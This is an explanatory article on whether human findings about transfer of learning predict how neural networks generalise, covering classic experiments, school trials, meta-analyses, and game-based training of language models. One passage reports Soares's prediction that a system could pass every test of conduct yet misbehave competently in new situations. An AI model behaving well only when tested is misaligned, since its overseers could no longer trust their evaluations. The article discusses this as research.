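# Where Findings About Transfer of Learning in People Do and Do Not Apply to Neural Networks

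## Why is human learning used to predict how AI systems generalise?

Transfer of learning is the effect that learning one task has on learning or performing another. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than a century, largely because schools depend on it. A pupil who practises percentages in an exercise book, for example, needs to use them later in a shop. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now study transfer in computer systems that learn from data. Such a system generalises when it does well on cases that were not in its training data, but how far it will generalise is often hard to predict. Many forecasts are therefore based on what psychologists know about people. The reasoning is that if people who practise one task get better at many others, AI systems should too, and if people don't, AI systems shouldn't either.

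Whether that is sound depends on how alike the two kinds of learner are, so it helps to know how the artificial kind learns.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, such as the text of an email into the probability that it is spam. The calculation passes through layers of simple units that loosely resemble brain cells. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight, and the weights store what the network has learned in training. According to *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a network can have trillions of weights.

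Nobody sets them by hand. The usual method is gradient descent. The network produces an output for a training example, and a score, the loss, measures how wrong the output was. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the training program nudges every weight a little that way before it goes on to more examples. In symbols:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

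Here $w$ is all the weights together, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size. A walker trying to reach the valley floor in thick fog does something similar, taking each step in a direction that slopes down underfoot.

Chatbots use language models, which are networks that predict text. Developers build these models in stages. In the first and broadest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. Given the words "beat the eggs until they are", a well-trained model puts a high probability on "fluffy" and hardly any on "Tuesday". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word (or piece of a word) that came next, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. According to the *International AI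 Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months, runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples.

Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A retailer might fine-tune a general model on a few thousand of its best replies to customers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, without needing sample answers, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores can come from people who say which reply they prefer, or from a program that checks whether a sum is right or a piece of code works.

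All of this is in-weights learning, which makes lasting changes to the model's weights. In-context learning does not change the weights. The model picks up a task from the prompt, the material that a user supplies with a request. If a user types three dates, each with its year-first version, and then a fourth date on its own, the model will usually give the year-first version of the fourth. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can work even for patterns that the model did not see in training. It also shows that, in the standard design of language model, a layer that processes a prompt with examples gives the same result as a layer with slightly different weights that processes the prompt without them. In that sense the examples act like a small dose of training, but the effect is gone in a new conversation without them because the stored weights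 have not changed.

### Transfer and interference

The vocabulary for transfer comes from psychology and education. In their encyclopedia article *Transfer of Learning*, Perkins and Salomon (1992) give the example of a driver who learns to handle a truck more quickly after learning to drive a car. They admit that no sharp line separates transfer from ordinary learning, since any later use of a lesson differs from the original in some way, even if only in the room or the time of day. People call it transfer when the difference is large enough that success is in doubt.

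Near transfer is transfer to a task much like the practised one, as when a garage mechanic repairs a new model of car with an engine much like the older ones. Far transfer is transfer to a task that shares little with the practised one on the surface, as when a chess player applies the principle of controlling the centre of the board to politics. Perkins and Salomon call near and far intuitive notions, with no strict measure of distance, and other writers draw the line elsewhere. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) describes far transfer as transfer from school subjects to settings outside school. A pupil who works out a discount in a shop has made a far transfer by that definition, but arguably a near one by Perkins and Salomon's. A report that "far transfer failed" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the tasks were.

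Transfer can also do harm, in which case it is called negative transfer. An English speaker who takes up German learns many of the words with almost no effort but puts the verbs in the wrong places by following English word order. Perkins and Salomon note that in people, negative transfer mostly causes trouble early on, and that learners correct for it with experience.

Negative transfer occurs when earlier learning impairs later learning. Interference is the reverse, where later learning damages earlier learning. For example, someone who changes the PIN on a bank card may forget the old one after using the new one for a year. Severe interference is called catastrophic forgetting, and *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) explains why neural networks are prone to it. A network has one finite set of weights. If it has learned task A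 and is then trained on task B, the weights move towards values that solve B but may not also solve A. If the training data no longer includes examples of A, the loss does not measure performance on A, so gradient descent does nothing to stop that performance from getting worse.

### From people to networks

Researchers turn to human learning partly because the mathematics of training cannot yet predict, on its own, how a network will generalise. Levine describes a well-known case in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. Two rules fitted that training perfectly, "go to the coin" and "move right". When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still handled the game's obstacles well, but its behaviour showed that it had learned to move right. According to Levine, researchers can observe afterwards which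 of several such rules a network has learned through gradient descent, but they cannot yet predict it. In September 2026 Levine still listed a one-dimensional version of the coin game as an open problem, even for a network with a layer only two units wide.

Researchers use human learning to predict how AI systems generalise because they have no other example of general intelligence to study. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) call humans "the only known agents capable of general intelligence", and recommend the brain as a model for safe AI partly because people cope well in conditions very unlike those they have experienced before. This is a reasonable starting point, but with only one species to study, it is difficult to tell which human features any general learner would share.

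How an AI system generalises affects whether its skills will carry over to new situations further than its good behaviour does. Nate Soares predicts in *A central AI alignment problem* that they will. If so, a system could pass all its developers' tests of conduct and still misbehave, very competently, in a situation unlike any of the tests.

Set out in full, the inference from people to networks has three steps:

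1. People show pattern X.
2. Networks resemble people in whatever causes X.
3. So networks will show X.

Writers tend to focus on step 1 and often leave step 2 unstated. People use the inference to reach opposite conclusions, which shows most clearly why this is a problem.

Some hold that human skill turned out to be astonishingly broad. Natural selection favoured ancestors who could avoid poisonous berries and form useful alliances, and the brains that came out of this can do astrophysics. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, an essay that lays out the case for an AI catastrophe premise by premise, goes so far as to explain "general intelligence" as whatever makes that possible in brains that evolved under no selection for astrophysics at all. Soares makes the same point with the moon landing, which did not require many generations of killing off the worst rocket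 engineers. He also offers a cause. Many different problems reward the same habits of accurate and useful thinking, so a learner that acquires those habits on one set of problems can use them on others. Training an AI system on many problems should then have the same result, and Soares expects systems that master fields well outside their training. (*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* objects that the human leap had causes peculiar to evolution.)

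Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people are specialists. They say evolution fitted people to the tasks that survival required, and that people feel general only because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, who is much weaker than a computer program that is not especially hard to write. Their co-author Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, had already argued this in public. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". Hassabis holds that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite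 memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. Both could be right, since Hassabis's claim assumes unlimited resources and theirs concerns the resources a brain actually has.

Daniel Kilov's *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) draws a similar picture from studies of experts. Radiologists search images for a living, but they were no better than other people at finding the hidden figure in *Where's Waldo?* pictures. Kilov suggests that advanced AI may likewise be an "archipelago of experts", a large number of separate skills with few connections between them. His argument is more about what should count as general intelligence than a strict prediction, but it makes narrowness seem normal for a capable mind.

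A third version comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. To explain why AI models scored so well on tests but made basic mistakes in ordinary use, Sutskever imagined two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and the other does very well after 100 hours. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are a more extreme case of the first student, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

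Soares and Goldfeder and colleagues both reason from how natural selection worked on the problems of ancestral life, but they reach opposite forecasts. They disagree partly because they count different things. The moon landing was the work of a very large number of specialists who drew on centuries of other people's discoveries, while the radiologists were tested individually. A species can have broad abilities even if each member's abilities are narrow, and it is not obvious whether a single large network should resemble the species or the individual.

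### A finding carries over only if its cause does

If human evidence can support either forecast, we can't use it to choose between them until we identify what caused the human pattern and check whether networks share that cause. This is step 2, which fails whenever the network lacks the cause of X.

Suppose pupils who spend three hours on long division do badly in the fractions lesson that follows, and somebody predicts that a network will also do badly at fractions if they come straight after a long run of division problems. If the pupils were simply tired, their results don't support the prediction, because networks do not get tired. Gradient descent applies the same rule to the millionth example as to the first. But the prediction would have some support if the pupils had got into the habit of dividing whenever they saw one number above another, since a network could acquire that habit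 from the same drill. The teacher could test this by giving another class three equally tiring hours of French verbs before the fractions lesson. If those pupils do just as badly at fractions, the division practice was not the cause.

A missing cause removes only one reason to expect the network to do badly. The network might still fail at fractions for a different reason, such as too few fraction problems in its training data.

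Those who forecast narrow AI give different causes for it. Goldfeder and colleagues point to competition under limited resources, and they argue for step 2 by saying that customers will drop AI systems that are too costly or too inaccurate at the work that matters, much as selection removes ill-adapted organisms. Kilov's explanation is that the range of acceptable responses shrinks as a task gets harder, so the knowledge behind top performance has to become more specialised. That might hold for networks as well, but it would have to be shown for a learner that can practise thousands of specialities at once. Sutskever blames the amount of drill in one field, which some models certainly undergo. Yet when Patel asked what the better student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever answered only that such students have "it", and added that he did not think pretraining had a human analogue.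 He later granted that childhood and evolution each have something in common with pretraining. The model in his comparison therefore shares the first student's drill, but it has also been through pretraining, which neither student has, and the comparison gives no way to tell how much difference that makes.

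## What have experiments found about transfer in people?

Most experiments on transfer follow a plan that Thorndike and Woodworth set out in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). The experimenter tests people on task B, trains them on task A until they improve, and then tests them on B again. If nothing else has happened in the meantime, the change in their performance on B is the effect of training on A.

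### Guessing the size of paper shapes

In one of their experiments, six people guessed the areas of pieces of paper. Some pieces were rectangles of almost the same proportions, and others were triangles, circles and irregular figures of similar size. The six then practised on rectangles only, making one to two thousand guesses and checking the true area after each one. Finally, they took the first test again without being able to check their answers. The table gives each person's average error after practice as a percentage of their average error before practice.

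| Person | Rectangles | Other shapes |
|---|---|---|
| T. | 67% | 70% |
| Be. | 29% | 19% |
| Br. | 61% | 83% |
| J. W. | 111% | 175% |
| W. | 26% | 118% |
| E. B. | 42% | 75% |

Five of the six people improved on rectangles. Four improved on other shapes, usually by less, and the other two got worse. By the end of practice, E. B.'s average error on rectangles was only 0.4 square centimetres, while the average error on the other shapes had fallen from 10.5 to 7.9.

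Be. is the exception, having noticed a tendency to guess wrong in one direction and learned to allow for it. This habit helps with circles as much as with rectangles. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads "only where identical elements are concerned", meaning that the two tasks must share some component. The component can be a habit like Be.'s or an idea, such as the remembered size of a rectangle that looks about as big as the triangle being judged.

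A person's typical error could jump even between neighbouring sizes. One person's was 6.2 square centimetres for rectangles of 41 square centimetres and 3.1 for rectangles of 42. That comparison rests on only ten guesses at each size, but such jumps were too common to be luck in four of the six data sets.

The experiment had a very small sample of six people and no untrained group for comparison. Any gains from simply taking the test a second time therefore counted as transfer, so the experiment probably made transfer look larger than it was. The theory is also weak because if an element can be anything from a shape to a habit of thought, researchers can always find a shared one after transfer has occurred. The theory is useful for prediction only if someone can list the shared elements beforehand.

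### Nine ways in which a task can be far

After a century of further experiments, researchers still disagreed about how common transfer is. According to *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, some hold that it is very hard to find and others that it is everywhere, if one knows where to look. Barnett and Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn* (2002), attribute the disagreement to the vagueness of "far" transfer, since two tasks can be far apart in one respect and close in another. They list nine dimensions on which tasks can differ, of which three describe what the learner carries over and six describe the change of setting.

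Chess lessons make a good example. English primary schools taught chess to nine- and ten-year-olds, and researchers looked for an effect on the children's national mathematics test. On the nine dimensions, the case looks roughly like this:

| Dimension | What it covers | From chess lessons to the mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | Fixed procedure or general principle | General habits, such as thinking ahead |
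| Performance change | Speed, accuracy or approach | Accuracy |
| Memory demands | Whether the learner must think of using the skill | High, as nothing in the test mentions chess |
| Knowledge domain | Subject matter | Far |
| Physical context | Place | Near, as both happen at school |
| Temporal context | Time since learning | Far, about a year |
| Functional context | Purpose | Fairly far, from a game to an exam |
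| Social context | Alone or with others | Fairly far, from an opponent to working alone |
| Modality | Form of the task | Far, from pieces on a board to a written paper |

In *Chess in Schools*, Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 100 schools, with 4,009 pupils, to offer chess or not. Children in the chess schools had 30 hours of lessons from an experienced player, generally in place of subjects such as music or PE. A year after the lessons ended, the researchers found no evidence of any gain in mathematics, reading or science, either for all pupils or for poorer pupils eligible for free school meals. Boredom is an unlikely explanation, since half the pupils liked the lessons a lot and only 8% disliked them.

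This was a surprise, because *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) had pooled 24 earlier studies and found a moderate benefit for mathematics. Sala, Foley and Gobet therefore questioned the trial in *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills* (2017). (Foley belonged to the charity that had provided the lessons.) They object that a test a year later would miss a short-lived gain, and that many pupils scored too close to full marks to show improvement. The first objection is fair, but they also concede that almost none of the earlier studies gave the comparison group an equally enjoyable activity, so any short-lived gain might have come from enthusiasm and had little to do with chess. The second can't explain much, because about half the pupils scored below 75% and had plenty of room to improve.

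### Pooling the studies

The most complete summary of research on cognitive training programmes is *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019), a second-order meta-analysis covering 332 samples with a total of 21,968 people. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and a second-order meta-analysis combines meta-analyses. Some participants had trained their working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds. Others had played video games, learned music or chess, or played "exergames", which combine mental and physical exercise.

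To compare results from different tests, they used a standardised effect size:

$$g = \frac{(\text{gain of trained group}) - (\text{gain of control group})}{\text{standard deviation before training}}$$

They also applied a small correction for sample size. If $g$ is 0.30, the average trained person scores higher than about 62% of the control group, assuming scores follow a bell curve and the groups started level. If $g$ is 0, training made no difference.

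| Studies included | Near transfer: from working-memory training to memory tests | Far transfer: from all programmes to other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| All, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only, corrected | 0.19 | 0.00 |

A passive control group carries on as usual, while an active control group does some other demanding activity. The difference matters because people who know they are getting special training may try harder or feel more confident on the final test. Two thirds of the apparent far transfer disappears when the control group is active, but most of the near transfer remains.

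Publication bias arises because journals prefer positive results. The typical group in these studies had about 20 people, too few to detect anything but a very large effect reliably. Sala and colleagues calculate that an effect of 0.30 would need about 175 people per group. Small studies that get published are therefore often the ones in which chance exaggerated the benefit. Their main correction fits a line through the results:

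$$g_i = b_0 + b_1 \, SE_i$$

Here $SE_i$ is the standard error of study $i$, a measure of its imprecision. The intercept $b_0$ estimates what a perfectly precise study would find.

The exact zero in the bottom row is less certain than it looks. Where the line gave no evidence of a real effect, Sala and colleagues chose whichever estimate was closest to zero, which pushes the average toward zero. But the figure of 0.04 with active control groups doesn't depend on that choice, and it is already tiny.

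Barnett and Ceci would object to any single number for far transfer, since it averages over tasks that are far in different ways. Sala and colleagues partly answer this objection. They found that average far transfer differed between training programmes and age groups no more than chance would produce, so there was no sign that some kinds of training worked and others didn't. However, their averages included only cognitive or academic tests taken immediately after training, so time, purpose and the form of the task varied much less than they do in ordinary life.

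The near-transfer results fit the idea of shared elements well. In Sala and Gobet's *Working memory training in typically developing children*, gains on memory tests grew in proportion to how closely the test resembled the training. Much of this work comes from the same few researchers, which calls for some caution, but other teams have found similar results. One exception was a meta-analysis in which a particular memory exercise raised reasoning scores by 0.24. Sala and colleagues note that this effect, too, disappears in studies with active control groups.

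### Evidence on the other side

Music lessons had the largest raw far-transfer effect of any programme in the 2019 analysis, at 0.19, but the effect fell to 0.03 with active control groups. Results also varied across the music studies more than chance would explain, so some kinds of lesson may help even though the average does not show it. In the studies with active control groups, however, this variation was only marginally significant.

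Memory training had a better result in a school trial. Allen-Kinross's *Online memory games can boost maths scores by 3 months, says EEF* describes a programme in 127 English schools in which Year 3 pupils, aged seven and eight, spent ten hours learning and practising strategies for retaining information. They made the equivalent of three extra months' progress in mathematics, though pupils on free school meals made only one. This is far transfer if distance is judged by subject, but it may be nearer if judged by shared elements, because a child can use a memory strategy directly in a sum, such as to keep 17 in mind while adding 26.

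School itself is a much bigger intervention than any of these. In 2018 Ritchie and Tucker-Drob pooled 142 estimates of its effect on intelligence scores, and *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* puts the number of people behind them at over 600,000. The difficulty is that children who score well also tend to stay in school longer, so a simple comparison would credit school with differences that were already there. Three research designs try to get around this, and *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) gives the pooled result for each:

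- Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling. The extra year was worth 5.23 IQ points.
- Where basic education lasted a year longer, the gain was 2.06 points.
- A year of higher education added 1.20 points.

The IQ scale has a standard deviation of 15, so these are effects of about 0.35, 0.14 and 0.08 on the scale used above. The last is doubtful because it comes from studies that follow people over time and adjust for their earlier test scores, which measure ability imperfectly. Of two people with the same earlier score, the one who goes to university may already have been more able. The other two have better support. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a Norwegian reform that raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different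 areas. Among more than 100,000 men who took an intelligence test for military service, each extra year of schooling raised scores by an average of 3.7 points.

Part of this could come from direct teaching, since schools teach vocabulary and arithmetic, which many intelligence tests include. But Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 children aged nine to eleven and found that schooling also raised their working memory and their ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. These gains don't necessarily reflect a general improvement in thinking, because according to *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, knowledge may help with reasoning and memory tests by giving people better strategies and test-taking skills.

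Sala and colleagues doubt that a few weeks of brain training could do more than school, because school itself has only a modest effect. That seems right. But they also call the lack of far transfer an invariant of human cognition, which the school results make hard to accept without qualification. A school year contains hundreds of hours of practice in many subjects. If it raises scores on tests that no teacher taught directly, the failure of 30 hours of chess to do the same doesn't show what thousands of hours of varied practice would do.

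The other important exception is the ACTIVE trial (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly), which recruited 2,802 Americans aged 65 and over, starting in 1998. According to *Incident Instrumental Activities of Daily Living Difficulty in Older Adults*, they received training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or were in a control group that had no contact with the trainers. In speed training, people practised finding visual information on a screen more quickly, in increasingly complex tasks. Those who were trained attended ten sessions of about an hour over six weeks, and some had booster sessions about one and three years later.

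For years the results resembled the rest of the literature. People improved mainly at what they had practised and reported slight benefits in daily tasks, according to *Alzheimer’s disease prevention*. In February 2026, however, researchers reported on dementia in 2,021 of the participants, using 20 years of insurance claims. According to EMJ's *20-Year Study*, people who had speed training and at least one booster were newly diagnosed at 0.75 times the rate of the control group (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.95). The other kinds of training, and speed training without boosters, had no significant effect.

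If the effect on dementia is real, it reaches very far, from a few hours of screen exercises to a medical diagnosis decades later. But only one of six combinations of training and booster sessions gave a clear result, which makes luck a more plausible explanation than it would be for a single comparison. People who complete booster sessions may also be healthier than those who drop out, and comparison with a no-contact control group cannot rule out a placebo effect. Even a real effect may not be transfer of learning in the usual sense, because training could delay dementia by protecting the brain from disease, without giving anyone a skill that they then use elsewhere.

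### Why related abilities can be trained separately

People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. The Conversation's *Does playing chess make you smarter*, for instance, reports a clear link between chess skill and general cognitive ability. Yet the English trial found no effect of chess practice on performance in other mental tasks.

The two facts are compatible because a correlation compares different people, while training changes one person. Richer households tend to have both better kitchens and better bathrooms, but a new kitchen does nothing for the bathroom. In a simple model, each score is a sum of two parts:

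$$\text{score on A} = c + s_A \qquad\qquad \text{score on B} = c + s_B$$

Here $c$ is whatever helps a person with both tasks, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are skills particular to each. When many tests share such a component, statisticians call it the general factor. If $c$ varies a lot between people, the scores on A and B will correlate. If practice on A raises only $s_A$, the score on B does not change. If everyone gained 15 points on A, the correlation would not change.

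Thorndike and Woodworth warned in 1901 that two abilities might correlate because people are born with more or less of both. For example, working-memory capacity correlates strongly with reasoning, but working-memory training leaves reasoning scores almost unchanged. Sala and colleagues infer that the training taught people to do memory tests without enlarging their capacity. That is plausible, but it assumes that more capacity would improve reasoning. If the two correlate only because they share a cause, training could enlarge capacity without improving reasoning.

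### What the experiments hold fixed

These experiments mostly measure how well people do on a test soon after training or later. They rarely measure how fast people then learn something new. Thorndike and Woodworth pointed out that practice on one task might not change how well people do on another, but might help them improve faster once they practice it. That benefit would not show up in a single test score.

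The people in these experiments were also well past infancy. The youngest pupils in the school trials were about seven, and everyone in ACTIVE was at least 65. Near transfer varied with age. Working-memory training raised memory scores by 0.45 in typically developing children and by 0.20 in adults. Far transfer was close to zero at every age tested, but none of the studies could test people whose brains were just starting to develop.

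The training was also short. People in ACTIVE trained for 10 to 12 hours before any booster sessions, and the chess lessons took 30 hours. A nine-year-old has been awake for about 40,000 hours, so the chess course took up less than a thousandth of the pupils' waking time up to then.

Random assignment gives the trained and untrained groups similar earlier experience, so comparing them measures only what the training added to that experience. Suppose chess teaches children to think before they act, but most nine-year-olds have already learned that from other games, their teachers and crossing the road. The trial would correctly find no benefit, even though a learner without that earlier experience might have gained a great deal. Nobody has a record of what each child had already learned, so the researchers cannot tell whether the lessons from chess failed to transfer or the children had already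 learned them elsewhere.

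## What transfers when a neural network is trained?

Anyone with the weights of a neural network can copy it in minutes, which researchers who study chess lessons cannot do with a child. Neural network researchers can give one copy extra training, leave the other alone, and test both. Because the copies were identical before the extra training, any difference in their scores must come from that training, apart from some chance variation.

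### From small games to mathematics

Two groups used this method in 2025 to study nearly the same question as the English chess trial. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on noughts and crosses, a poker game with only three cards, and a simple negotiation game. One model plays both sides, so the opponent gets stronger as the model does. On each turn the model writes out some reasoning and then a move. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and reinforcement learning makes the winner's text more likely and the loser's less likely.

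Whoever moves first at noughts and crosses has an advantage, so a win by that player is weaker evidence of good play. Liu and colleagues therefore adjust each result:

$$A = R - b$$

Here $R$ is the result and $b$ is a running average of results for that side in that game. If the first player nearly always wins, another win hardly changes the weights.

Training ran for 400 steps of 128 samples each and included no mathematics problems. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on eight tests, six in mathematics and two covering science and other subjects.

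| Model | Before training | After copying expert games | After playing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points. The Llama model, which already followed instructions, gained 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had already been trained in reasoning, gained 1.4. Chance could account for much of these two smaller gains, because some of the tests have only 30 questions. Training on the poker game alone raised the smallest model's score from 34.0 to 43.4, almost as much as training on all three games.

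Liu and colleagues think the games build habits of thought that also help in mathematics. They used another language model to look for such habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the game-trained model split the problem into cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It worked out expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which makes sense because few mathematics problems involve a gamble. This explanation applies Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of shared elements and identifies what the elements are. But a habit that is equally common in games and mathematics may not have transferred from one to the other, since a pretrained model has already been trained on plenty of mathematics that proceeds by cases.

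In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes pictures as well as text, on two games. In their version of Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a ten-by-ten grid, and the model has to name the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it sees two views of an object and has to tell whether the object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. After 36,000 examples of each game, the model's score rose from 47.7% to 50.6% on mathematics problems with pictures, from 44.8% to 57.1% on geometry, and from 54.9% to 81.7% on arithmetic and spatial questions about scenes made of blocks. Snake helped more with coordinates, and Rotation with angles and lengths, as we would expect if transfer depends on what the tasks have in common.

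Xie and colleagues also varied the Snake training:

| Training on Snake | Mathematics | Geometry | Block scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 |
| The same, without hints on how to reason | 48.0 | 50.1 | 80.4 |
| The same, with random moves marked as correct | 47.5 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| Copying the correct answers | 38.0 | 32.1 | 71.5 |

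Some of the hints were mathematical. One was to find the nearest apple by adding the horizontal and vertical distances. Without the hints, the gain in mathematics shrinks from 1.7 points to 0.3, so most of the apparent transfer from Snake to mathematics could come from the mathematics in the hints. The gains in geometry and on block scenes depend less on the hints.

One of their comparisons is much less impressive than it looks. They report that the model trained on both games beat a rival trained on mathematics by 28.7 points in geometry. But the rival scored 3.8% on one of the two geometry tests, on which the original model had scored 45.6%. The rival probably gave its answers in a form that the marking program did not accept, since training on mathematics is unlikely to have removed nearly all its ability in geometry. On the other test, the rival scored slightly higher than the model trained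 on games, by 53.1% to 51.0%.

### Copying games and playing them

The last row of the Snake table shows that the training method can matter more than the subject. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, trains a model to reproduce sample answers. On the same Snake data, SFT lowered the model's scores by almost 10 points in mathematics and 13 in geometry, while reinforcement learning raised both.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) describes a similar contrast within single tasks, such as finding a route through a visual environment. Models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) coped when the rules or images changed, while models trained on sample answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), tended to keep applying the rules from training. The researchers still had to start with SFT, because without it the format of the model's answers was too unstable for RL to work well.

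The contrast in that title is too simple, however. In *SPIRAL*, supervised fine-tuning on 25,000 games played by a larger language model raised the average score of four of the five models. The Snake moves, by contrast, came from a small game-playing program that produces no reasoning in words. Copying moves without reasoning may train a model to answer without thinking, which would hurt it in mathematics. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also seeks an explanation in the data, and tries to close the gap by filtering the examples that the model copies. It notes that small models sometimes reason better after copying a stronger model's answers than after reinforcement learning.

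Training on mathematics itself gives equally mixed results. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 models with high mathematics scores on other kinds of reasoning and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation. The gains carried over to other areas in some models but not in others. Anyone predicting that mathematics training will transfer therefore needs to specify how the model will be trained and on what.

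### Did the games teach the model anything?

A pretrained model might already be able to split a problem into cases but seldom do so. Training that makes the model do this more often would elicit the skill rather than teach it. Similarly, a bilingual waiter who starts greeting customers in French when the manager asks already knew French.

An ordinary test score cannot separate the two, because it rises in both cases. One way to tell is to let the model try each problem many times before the extra training. If it has probability $p$ of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is:

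$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 2% of single attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. If training then raises its success rate to 60%, the model seems to have acquired a new ability, although it could already solve the problem. If its success rate was zero before training, more attempts would not have helped, so the model must have learned something from training. To distinguish these cases, researchers can compare the trained and untrained copies as the number of attempts grows. If the untrained copy catches up, training mostly elicited an ability the model already had.

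The test has two weaknesses. Some competition problems have a whole number from 0 to 999 as the answer, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time, and so somebody also has to check the reasoning. And a thousand failures show only that $p$ is probably below 0.003, not that it is zero.

Training can produce a new ability by improving steps the model can already do. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a quadrillion attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises each step to 99%, the model will complete the proof about 60% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but completing the proof is, in practice, a new ability. Whether training elicits an ability or teaches one can therefore depend on whether we look at the steps or the whole task.

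A researcher could also start with a network that has random weights and no pretraining. It could not read a mathematics question before or after learning poker, so its test scores would be useless. The researcher could instead train it on poker and then on mathematics, and count how many mathematics examples it needs compared with a network that never learned poker. This would measure the faster learning that Thorndike and Woodworth thought a single test might miss. A less drastic version would pretrain a small network on text with every argument by cases removed, then test whether learning poker teaches it to argue by cases.

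Several results suggest that training on games drew out abilities the model already had more than it taught new ones. Against a commercial model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model in *SPIRAL* won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses, while a player that moved at random won 24.5%. The base model won only 0.2% of its games of Pig, a dice game. After training on noughts and crosses alone, it won 97.6% at Pig, the same score as an instruction-tuned model that Liu and colleagues tested for comparison. Noughts and crosses has no dice, so it cannot have taught the model when to stop rolling. Very likely the base model had been making illegal or unreadable moves, and almost any training that required a valid answer would have fixed that. Part of the gain in mathematics may have the same source, since a correct solution gets no credit if the marking program can't find the answer in it.

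On the block scenes, Xie and colleagues' model reached 81.7% after training on games. Rival models that started from the same original but trained on mathematics reached 79.3%, 82.4% and 83.4%. Since such different training produced such similar gains, the most likely explanation is again that the original model already had the ability.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found the pattern on a larger scale. It used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen2.5 models, with about 7 billion and 32 billion weights, on mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Performance in mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining data, readily improved after training in other domains. This would be expected if reinforcement learning elicited existing abilities, because it could elicit only what the models had learned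 in pretraining.

Practice with the form of an answer cannot fully explain the transfer. In the Snake run with random moves marked as correct, the model still had to answer in the same form, but it gained almost nothing except 2.7 points in geometry. Accurate marking therefore mattered too, and it may have helped by rewarding careful reasoning, which the model could already do. When Liu and colleagues left out their adjustment for each side's average result, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning fell from 44% to 40%.

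### Chess lessons and poker training

A gain of ten points from three small games need not contradict the chess trial, in which 30 hours of lessons did not improve children's mathematics, because the base models started from a different state than the pupils. Nine-year-olds know what a test is and try to answer the questions, whereas a base model has learned to continue text and may follow an exam question with another exam question. Models that already answered questions properly make a fairer comparison, and in *SPIRAL* they gained very little. Xie and colleagues' model is an exception, since it had been through instruction training and still gained 12.3 points in geometry, though only 2.9 in mathematics.

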